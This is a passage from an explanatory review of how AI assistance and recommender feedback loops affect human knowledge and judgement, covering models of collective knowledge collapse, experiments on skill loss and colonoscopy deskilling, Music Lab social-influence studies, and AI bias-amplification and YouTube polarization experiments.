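Raising the accuracy from 1.0 to 1.1 hardly affects the community with an elasticity of 2, but the other community eventually loses all its shared knowledge, because its high-knowledge state disappears at an accuracy of about 1.04. A low elasticity rules out such a jump, but even with an elasticity of 2, knowledge approaches zero as the advice becomes more and more accurate.

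The collapse would also be slow. In this example, even if everybody stopped learning at once, the chance of knowing the general answer would take 20 rounds to fall from 97% to 50%, and it would fall more slowly if people still learned a little. Someone who compared people's success before and after the assistant arrived might see only an improvement.

### The best level of accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare as people's average success minus the cost of their effort, once the community has settled down. Under a mild condition, welfare in both regimes rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls. In the community with an elasticity of 10, welfare is 0.73 without AI and peaks at 0.77 when accuracy is about 0.7. It falls to 0.72 at an accuracy of 1.0 and is zero past the threshold.

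The best accuracy in this example is about two thirds of the collapse threshold. As the number of people who share knowledge becomes very large, this fraction approaches 1/α, where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises and the elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 10 means α = 1.1, so the best accuracy would be 91% of the threshold. Collapse of this kind requires an elasticity above 4, which means α is below 1.25 and this limit is always above 80%. A regulator aiming for the best accuracy in a very large community would have to set it less than 20% below the threshold, without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

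Wider sharing makes people better off at any accuracy that leaves the high-knowledge state in place. It also raises the threshold, but only with the logarithm of the number of people. With an elasticity of 10, making an already huge community ten times larger would raise it by about 0.46.

The other remedy is to limit accuracy by adding noise to the advice. If knowledge has already fallen too far, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend withdrawing the advice until knowledge recovers, then allowing advice up to the best accuracy. The table shows why withdrawal comes first. A community that has fallen to 50% can't recover if a regulator only reduces the accuracy to 1.0, because the border there is 67%. Withdrawing the advice lowers the border to 14%, so the community recovers.

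Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider a cap politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in an international limit. They think individual professions could regulate advice more easily, and that better sharing is the more promising remedy.

### Would people really stop?

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also learn because of licensing rules, legal liability, reputation and interest in the subject. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic, and MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their model, describes learning in such professions as "sticky". A single elasticity is therefore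 unlikely to fit the whole economy, and knowledge might collapse in some fields while declining slowly in others.

The model leaves out the possibility that people may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they find. Kallel and El Louadi add that earlier warnings about writing, printing and the internet turned out to be exaggerated. This is a reason for some scepticism about warnings over AI, but unlike a book, an assistant can also do people's reasoning for them.

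Another objection is that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one round. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that real communities include older experts who pass on knowledge because they care about their apprentices or their field. She compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution supported children after their own childbearing years. AI advice about particular cases doesn't remove these experts' reason to teach, so shared knowledge never falls to zero.

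The worked example suggests that this objection is stronger than it sounds. Suppose a few experts always contribute new knowledge equal to 1% of what the whole community produced before AI. With an elasticity of 10, the long-run chance of knowing the general answer is 87% at an accuracy of 1.0 and 69% at 1.1, and it never falls below 59%. Each accuracy has only one steady state, so the tipping point disappears, but the decline is still steep. The diehards in the earlier example had the same effect, but they had to make up more than a ninth of the population.

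This depends on young people becoming such experts. If they learn only to help with their own cases, the supply of experts might eventually run out too, and the 1% wouldn't stay constant.

AI itself may also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in two extensions of their model. If AI produces a constant flow of new general knowledge, zero general knowledge is no longer a steady state, as with Robbins's experts, but more accurate personal advice still reduces shared knowledge.

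In the other extension, AI gets better at pooling what people discover as its personal advice improves. If this effect is weak enough, shared knowledge still vanishes in the end. To prevent that, each additional unit of accuracy would have to multiply the capacity for sharing by about 150 with an elasticity of 10, or by about 7 with an elasticity of 4. Neither extension covers an AI whose own discoveries grow without limit as it improves, which might be the most important case.

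The conditions also change if people can separate the two kinds of learning. In a third extension, the general knowledge a person produces is proportional to their effort raised to a power β. If β is 1/2, a person who makes a quarter of the effort still produces half as much general knowledge, and collapse requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4.

### Other models of skill and dependence

Several other models from 2026 have tipping points, but for different reasons. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people who lose their skills by delegating work to AI. In the model, skill grows with practice and fades with disuse, and people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

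In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stays above 0.80 (out of 1) as long as the AI's capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply.

A steep change in the average isn't necessarily a tipping point, though. Without noise, the model's equations have two stable states for any AI capability below 1, in which people either keep all of their skill or lose it. The full-skill state disappears only at 1. In the simulation, random fluctuations push people out of that state at lower capabilities, which Park and colleagues compare to noise-induced tipping. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends on how strong the fluctuations are, and an average of 0.59 may reflect a mixture of skilled and dependent people.

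Park and colleagues fit the rate of forgetting to four studies of pupils, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS. Each fit adjusts one number to match one observed decline, so it can't test the model. With three parameters, the model also fits well to mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the technology in that analysis is internet access, so it provides little evidence about a threshold for AI.

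Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible is also doubtful, because a person in the model stays trapped only if they keep delegating. Under the model's learning equation, someone with no skill left who stops using AI completely regains half of full capability in about the time it then takes to get from half to 99%.

In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) examines people's ability to find a new approach when circumstances change. People maintain this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and making mistakes. An assistant that answers straight away reduces this exploration. People may not notice that they are losing the ability while they work on familiar tasks, because they need it only when the tasks change.

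In Battu's worked example, this capacity settles at 95% of its maximum without AI. It settles at 71% at an AI intensity of 0.5 and at 50% at 0.583, the highest intensity at which it can stay above zero. Beyond that, it eventually falls to zero. Lowering the intensity back below 0.583 may not restore lost capacity (hysteresis), but giving up AI entirely does if capacity is still above 5%. The tipping point comes from Battu's assumption that capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild when little of it is left. Under the opposite assumption, recovery is smooth. If the assistant encourages exploration, for instance by suggesting competing explanations for the user to test, more AI increases capacity.

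*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) attributes the danger to how people judge risk. Cognitive debt is the stock of work that people have produced with AI and couldn't reproduce or check without it. It does no harm until the AI fails. People estimate the risk of failure from how often they have seen the AI fail, so a long period without failures makes them feel safer and rely on AI more, while the true risk rises with their debt. If they lowered their estimate by 10% after each period without a failure, it would fall by 88% in 20 periods.

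Past reliability would then be a poor guide to the future. But Meng assumes that people estimate risk this way, and notes that those who understood the whole process might not become less worried during a quiet period.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of possible outcomes. In its model, accumulated knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems support each other, and AI can strengthen or weaken each of them and the links between them. For example, AI might weaken reasoning directly but help people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, both decline. If the benefit is more than about 1.9 times as large as the harm, both improve. In between, knowledge increases while reasoning gets worse.

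The model can also have a vanishing steady state. If AI affects only the link from reasoning to knowledge, this happens when AI's negative effect at full strength would be at least 23% larger than reasoning's contribution to knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues stress that they have "systematically varied rather than fitted" the parameters for AI's influence. Their model therefore shows which outcomes follow from different assumptions, but not which outcome to expect.

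Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also describe a critical level of reliance on AI, beyond which human thinking, data quality and AI models all get worse. However, for any fixed level of reliance above zero, the equations in their simulation have only one steady state, which is stable and moves continuously as reliance increases, so the response is gradual by the definitions used here. The threshold they mark is only the steepest part of the curve. They also say they haven't validated the model quantitatively.

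Models in which people copy knowledge from an AI suggest another way to escape this outcome. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can either learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracks the population's average. Copying takes little effort, but it doesn't make the population more successful in the long run unless people start learning for themselves again when a copied answer fails. The same review describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which the benefit of AI declines with use and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

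### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The most direct evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The study compared this with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general decline in such websites is a less likely explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on topics that ChatGPT covers well.

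These declines fit the model's assumption that people share less when they can get personal help. They don't show that programmers know less, or that the remaining answers have become worse. Some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company websites, where researchers can't count it.

The Stack Overflow figure isn't enough to calculate the elasticity either, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for posting a question. A drop of a quarter would imply an elasticity of 4 if the reward fell by 7%, and 2 if it fell by 13%.

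Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how public contributions change as companies introduce assistants at different times. Researchers would have to count people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less. Even then, they would learn only how quickly contributions respond in the short run, whereas the model's threshold depends on how much effort people make after norms and institutions have adjusted.

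### Worse performance after a few minutes with AI

Randomised experiments show that people can do worse on their own after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who hadn't.

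A design flaw may explain part of this gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap was smaller (71% against 77%) but still statistically significant, while the difference in how often people skipped problems was not significant.

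How people used the AI may matter a lot. Those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had AI but didn't use it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect who they were, although their scores on the earlier test were similar.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, probably too short a time for participants to forget how to add fractions. They may instead have been less willing to work hard after getting easy answers, especially as their pay didn't depend on solving the problems. If so, the experiment measures effort, which is what matters in the model, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

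*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial of how AI assistance affects learning a new skill, rather than keeping an old one. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers had to use a programming library that none of them knew. Anthropic reports that those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. They weren't significantly faster either. Participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

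A field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, described by Jolakoski and colleagues, supports Battu's point that an assistant's long-run effect depends on what it leaves for the user to do. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better in mathematics practice, but then scored 17% below the control group in an exam without AI. A version of GPT-4 with safeguards for learning improved practice results even more and caused no significant deficit in the exam.

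People may not realise how much they depend on the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Again, this difference could be due to who chose to ask. But those who asked did better with the AI than they did alone afterwards, so they or an employer would overestimate their unaided ability by looking only at their assisted work.

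*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these trials and concludes that they don't establish lasting skill loss. To show that, researchers would have to spend months following people who already had a skill.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

The closest thing to such a test comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can highlight suspicious areas on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before four centres introduced such a system with those performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

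Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so the decline may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, although it should have if the doctors had become less skilled.

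A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
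|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after AI in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian data therefore make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these six doctors, but a smaller loss is compatible with both studies.

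The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so experience gained during the trial could have offset a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, since not every growth of 5 millimetres is an adenoma.

Two papers propose better study designs. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes defining skill loss as the difference between how people perform after losing access to an algorithm and how they would have performed if they had never used it. Researchers could estimate this by randomly choosing who gets the algorithm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests giving a tool to teams in random order until every team has it,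 and regularly testing them without it. Randomly chosen teams would also receive extra training, to test whether practice prevents a decline.

To look for a tipping point, researchers would also have to give teams assistants of different accuracy, wait until the teams' knowledge stops changing, and then see whether teams that go back to a less accurate assistant recover their knowledge.

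## Experiments that run the same loop several times with people

Such an experiment would need several teams at each level of accuracy, because one team's history can't show how sensitive its outcome is. If a single team loses a skill, the loss may have been inevitable, or it may have resulted from a few chance events in the first weeks. The WildChat data have the same weakness, since they record only one history of ChatGPT and its users. An experimenter can start several copies of a loop under identical conditions, with different people in each and no contact between them. If the outcomes differ by more than sampling error would explain, they depend on early chance events.

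### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same loop several times with pop music. In these experiments, usually called Music Lab, they showed 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose which songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

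The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each participant, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. The second time, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the website a very simple adaptive system.

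The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group in both experiments, and higher with the ranked list than with the grid.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between each pair of worlds. If a song gets 2%, 3% and 7% of the downloads in three worlds, the differences are 1, 4 and 5 points, which average 3.3. Some difference would arise even if people didn't influence each other, so the researchers also split the independent group in two at random, 1,000 times, and compared the halves. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did, and the ranked list made them differ more than the grid did.

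Quality still limited how far a song could rise or fall. Salganik and colleagues define a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group, where people couldn't see what others chose. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. Two strengths of influence are too few to tell whether this happens gradually or at a threshold. The ranked list strengthened the signal, but it also made people scroll to reach the songs at the bottom, so those songs could lose downloads even among people who didn't care about the counts.

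### Giving the worse option a head start

Worlds that differ when an experiment ends might have become alike if it had run longer. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt checked this by splitting the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and comparing each half's ranking of the songs with their ranking by quality. The table gives the correlations between these rankings, averaged over the eight worlds, where 1 would mean the rankings are the same. The last column shows what people who couldn't see the download counts would have produced with the same number of downloads.

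| Experiment | Earlier half | Later half | Later half without social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ranked list | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. That conclusion fits the worlds with the grid better than those with the ranked list. In the one exception, a world with the ranked list, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the other worlds. This might be lasting luck or just noise.

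A more direct test is to start a loop in the wrong state and see whether it recovers. Salganik and Watts (2008) did this with 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray*. After a start-up period, they inverted the song ranking by swapping the download counts of the most and least downloaded songs, the second and second-to-last, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

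Van de Rijt used the same data to compare the songs within each of the 24 swapped pairs. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. Even the top song, which had dropped to the bottom of the list, got more downloads than its rival among the later participants in both worlds (75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other). The two findings are compatible, since a song can gain downloads from a false lead for a long time while the lead shrinks. But the experiment ended before the correction was complete, so it can't rule out that some worse songs would have stayed ahead.

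A false lead lasts only if newcomers choose the leading option at least as often as the people before them did. In Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments in the 1950s, they chose it much less often. When every actor gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, 37% of real participants gave it too. When one person answered correctly, only 9% gave the wrong answer. An error that shrinks this quickly won't last long, so even these experiments show a loop that corrects itself.

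Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough for a false lead to be corrected. In it, 5,068 online participants made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two invented election candidates. In a control group that had no information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Another group of about 3,500 people saw counts that began with a false lead of roughly 93% for that option. About half of the first 100 people followed the false majority, but the option the control group preferred eventually won all seven contests. Over the whole run, the share who chose the other option was within 5 percentage points of the control group's share.

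The result changed when popularity also determined which options people could see. In a further group of 550 people, each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly picked predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software recorded it as the newcomer's choice. The worse option now locked in for two of the seven questions. On one of those two, only 31% of the control group had preferred it.

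Some algebra shows why. If the worse option has a share x, a newcomer sees only that option with probability x² and gets a choice with probability 2x(1 − x). If a fraction q of those with a choice take the worse option, its share among newcomers is

x² + 2x(1 − x) · q

and this is larger than x whenever q is above one half. At a share of 93%, only 13% of newcomers have a choice at all. If half of them take the worse option, its share stays at 93%, whereas with free choice the same behaviour would pull it quickly towards 50%. The false majority therefore remains on display and keeps persuading people. In the two questions that locked in, 54% and 55% of those who had a choice took the worse option.

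A recommender that mostly shows people what is already popular is more like this last group than like a download counter, so Van de Rijt's conclusion that social influence usually corrects itself is less reassuring for recommenders than for bestseller lists.

False up-votes and false down-votes can affect later votes differently. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. Comments that started with one false up-vote were more likely to get further up-votes. Those that started with a false down-vote got more down-votes but also more up-votes, and ended up no worse than untouched comments. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports experimental evidence that social influence needn't make a market unpredictable.

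The options stay the same in all these experiments, but *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) studied a market in which they changed. Its 1,008 participants picked images from this market and made their own modified versions. Seeing popularity ratings limited how much they innovated.

### Which party ends up with which opinion

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports far less self-correction in two experiments with 4,581 people. American participants named their party and said whether they agreed with each of 20 statements about social issues. In eight of the worlds, they first learned whether Republicans or Democrats in their own world had agreed more so far. The message was in red or blue and didn't include the size of the difference.

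The parties became much more divided than in a control group without this information, and the larger the division, the less predictable it was. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party that had been less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more in at least one world. Which party came to favor a statement could depend on who had answered first. The parties mostly differed little on these statements to begin with, so the result may not apply to issues on which they already disagree strongly.

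*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why these worlds locked in while van de Rijt's corrected themselves. Suppose that 45% of people choose option A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular, so the difference in appeal, d, is 0.10. Suppose also that the share of newcomers who choose A jumps from 35% to 55% when A moves from just behind B to just ahead. The size of this jump, M, is the marginal majority effect, here 0.20. Since 55% is more than half, A can keep its lead even though people like it less. If the jump were only from 42.5% to 47.5%, A would lose its lead again.

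Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the worse option can stay ahead permanently whenever M is larger than d. In the example, the chance that it does is at least 13%. This chance can be calculated exactly if people notice only which option leads, as in Macy's experiment, and the table gives the results for d = 0.10 and two options that start level.

| Jump M | Chance that the worse option stays ahead for good | Its long-run share if it does | Its long-run share otherwise |
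|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | – | 42.5% |
| 0.10 | 0% | – | 40% |
| 0.12 | 8% | 51% | 39% |
| 0.15 | 16% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.20 | 24% | 55% | 35% |
| 0.30 | 32% | 60% | 30% |

This loop has a tipping point at M = 0.10, where a second stable outcome appears. But the chance of reaching that outcome rises gradually from zero, so a small step past the threshold changes few worlds. The average over many worlds doesn't show the tipping point. From M = 0.10 to M = 0.30, the worse option's average share is 40% in every row, because the worlds where it wins offset its larger losses in the others.

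Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared this condition with data from Macy's experiment, van de Rijt's, and a third with 30 puzzles and trivia questions. They could estimate M and d for 55 questions. The worse option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and for 5 of the other 26.

The wording of the message probably explains much of the difference between Macy's results and van de Rijt's. The signal weakens as a lead shrinks if people see exact counts, but people who see only a colour get the same signal whether the lead is one vote or a landslide. A designer could therefore move a loop across the threshold by replacing numbers with a "most popular" label.

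These data come closer than any others in this section to showing a real threshold with results from people on both sides of it. However, nobody varied M while holding everything else fixed. M differed because the questions differed, and the main analysis estimated it from the same answers that determined whether lock-in had occurred. A test on separate parts of the data gave only moderate support. Some worlds had only 100 participants, and the better option might have caught up in a longer run.

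### A small bias passed through an AI

A download counter only adds up people's choices. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a neural network instead. The paper reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then for 300 rounds in which they saw the AI's answer after giving their own.

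| Stage | Answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% |
| First 50 people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | about 65% |
| Next 50 people, before seeing the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| The same people, first 50 rounds with the AI | 50.7% |
| The same people, last 50 rounds with the AI | 61.4% |

The people in the last row had learned to see more sadness. They weren't copying the AI, because they gave these answers before they saw its answer to the same faces.

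The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it labelled every group sad. The network was trained only to match the answers it was given, and when those answers have nothing to do with the faces, it can do no better than always choosing "sad", which is right 53% of the time.

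When people took the AI's place in the chain, the bias didn't grow. Those who learned from the first group's answers chose "sad" 54.8% of the time, and the people who then saw those answers showed no significant change. Part of the difference came from whether people believed their partner was an AI or a person. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 17% when the researchers presented the same AI as a person.

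In one pass through this chain, a bias of 3 points grew to 11. If every pass amplified the bias like this, the unbiased state would be unstable and the bias would grow until something stopped it. But the experiment did not train a second AI on the new answers. People who follow an AI may answer more consistently, which would leave less noise for the next AI to exploit. The first group, which worked without an AI, also corrected itself, choosing "sad" 56.7% of the time in its first 25 rounds and 51.9% afterwards.

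The whole chain also ran only once. If the first 50 people had happened to lean towards "happy", the AI might have exaggerated that instead. Repeating it with many different first groups would show whether chance differences early on decide the direction, as they did in Macy's worlds.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 rounds each. One was always correct, one was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was equally far off but in random directions. The biased algorithm raised people's average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and the noisy one did not significantly change their bias or error.

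Longer exposure strengthened both effects. In follow-ups with 50 people each, who worked with a single algorithm for five blocks of rounds, the biased algorithm shifted estimates by 5.0 points on average and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6. Participants in the original version thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two influenced them about equally. The feedback is therefore harmful or helpful depending on whether the algorithm is biased or accurate, and people are poor at telling which kind they are getting.

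A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that many people already had access to. It drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces that differed in race and sex. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, this share didn't change significantly.

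### Small effects on YouTube

Political opinions may be harder to shift than impressions of faces or dots. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube. They used it to run four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people.

In the first three experiments, people watched up to five videos and chose each next one from four recommendations. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the rest, two did. A session lasted 23 minutes on average.

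The one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos watched was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the two clear exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. The fourth experiment tested for a "rabbit hole" effect by showing some people increasingly extreme videos and others equally extreme ones throughout, and this made no detectable difference either.

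The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect on most people is unlikely. Yet the gap between these results and Glickman and Sharot's is smaller than it looks. The shift in the first dot experiment was 2 points on a scale of 100, which would be 0.02 here and might well have gone unnoticed. (The scales measure very different things, so this is only a rough comparison.)

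The long-run effect depends on how much of a small shift remains when the next session starts. Suppose each session moves someone by 0.01, which is too little for these experiments to detect. If half of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total never exceeds 0.02. If nothing fades, it reaches 0.30 after 30 sessions. A single session can't distinguish these cases, and Liu, Hu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of exposure over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

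The experiment also left out half of the loop, because the system never learned from the participants. The researchers had collected the recommendations from YouTube beforehand, without personalisation. The chatbots in the sycophancy experiments didn't train on participants' reactions either.

### How many worlds it takes to find a threshold

None of these experiments varied one parameter finely enough to locate a tipping point. Music Lab tested two strengths of influence, and the YouTube experiments tested two mixes of recommendations. Of the experiments with people described so far, the game with the bar tested the most settings, seven speeds for the machine, but theory predicts a gradual response in that game.

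The table for the marginal majority effect shows why such a search would need many participants. Just past the threshold, at M = 0.12, the worse option wins in 8% of worlds. An experiment with eight worlds would miss this outcome about half the time, and an experiment would need about 35 worlds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 230 participants per world, as in Macy's data, that means about 8,000 people for a single value of M.

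Even then, the result would be hard to recognise. The worse option's stable share at M = 0.12 is 51%, but in a world of 230 people, chance would typically move its share by about 3 points. Researchers would need thousands of people in each world to tell a lasting lead from a temporary one. It would be easier to give each option a large false lead in some worlds, as van de Rijt did for one option, and see whether the shares converge. Having each participant answer many questions also helps, because each question then has its own history.

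Long randomised trials of chatbots have a different problem. A trial that gives thousands of people a chatbot for several months can measure its average effect precisely, and repeated tests can show whether small shifts accumulate. But if they all use the same model, and the company retrains it on everyone's conversations, the trial contains only one history of the larger loop, however many people take part. To get eight histories, a company would have to split its users into eight groups and train a separate model on each group's conversations.

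Such a trial runs the loop between one user and one chatbot thousands of times, but with a different person each time. Two users who end up far apart may have been different from the start. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups but not within them. Researchers could still check whether the treatment group's outcomes form two clusters that the control group lacks, which would suggest two stable states even if both groups have the same average.

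## Predicting what an adaptive assistant will do after deployment

Two clusters in the results of a finished trial can show that a loop has two stable states, but a company would rather know this before it releases an assistant. To predict which state its users will end up in, the company needs to know the value of the control parameter, the threshold, and whether the distance between them is larger than the errors in its estimates.

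### One forecast with two outcomes

In the worked example at the start, a stands for how strongly an assistant attracts people, and the habit of doing a task oneself dies out if a is above 0.50. Suppose 60% of people still have the habit, and a survey shows that a is between 0.43 and 0.47, with every value equally likely. That share will then settle between 67% and 76%, which is precise enough for most plans.

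If an equally precise survey instead puts a between 0.48 and 0.52, there is a 50% chance that the share settles between 50% and 64%, and a 50% chance that it falls to zero. The average outcome is about 30%, but no value of a in this range makes the loop settle there, so an employer who planned for 30% would be wrong.

A better survey may not improve the forecast much. If it narrows the range to 0.49–0.51, the chance of collapse is still 50%. It removes the doubt only when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Even a correct forecast of collapse may look wrong for months, because the share stays near one half before it falls.

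The forecaster may also be wrong about the threshold. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, the bank still settled when sensitivity was far above their theorem's limit, and in the worked example a minority of diehards can remove the threshold altogether.

### When differences between users help

A population can be easier to predict than its individual members. In Shirali's example of the music app, steering the algorithm is worthwhile for users who look more than 10 steps ahead, or more than 3.3 steps if the app has a button. If users' horizons are spread evenly from 2 to 12 steps, steering is worthwhile for 20% of them without the button and 87% with it. Each user either steers or doesn't, so a small error about the threshold can reverse the prediction for a user near it, but an error of one step changes the predicted share of users who steer by only 10 percentage points.

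The same applies to the cost of a click. Adding 0.1 to the cost raises the required horizon by one step, so another 10% of users no longer steer. The share who steer falls steadily from 92% at zero cost to 20% at a cost of 0.72.

This smoothing occurs only if users' horizons differ enough. If all their horizons were between 6 and 7 steps, lowering the requirement from 10 steps to 7.5 would change nothing, and lowering it further to 5.5 would make everyone steer.

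Prediction can also fail when one algorithm serves everybody. In Shirali's model, the algorithm opens every session with calm music once 20% of users want it. If that share rises from 19% to 21%, the first song changes for all users, even if they differ widely in patience.

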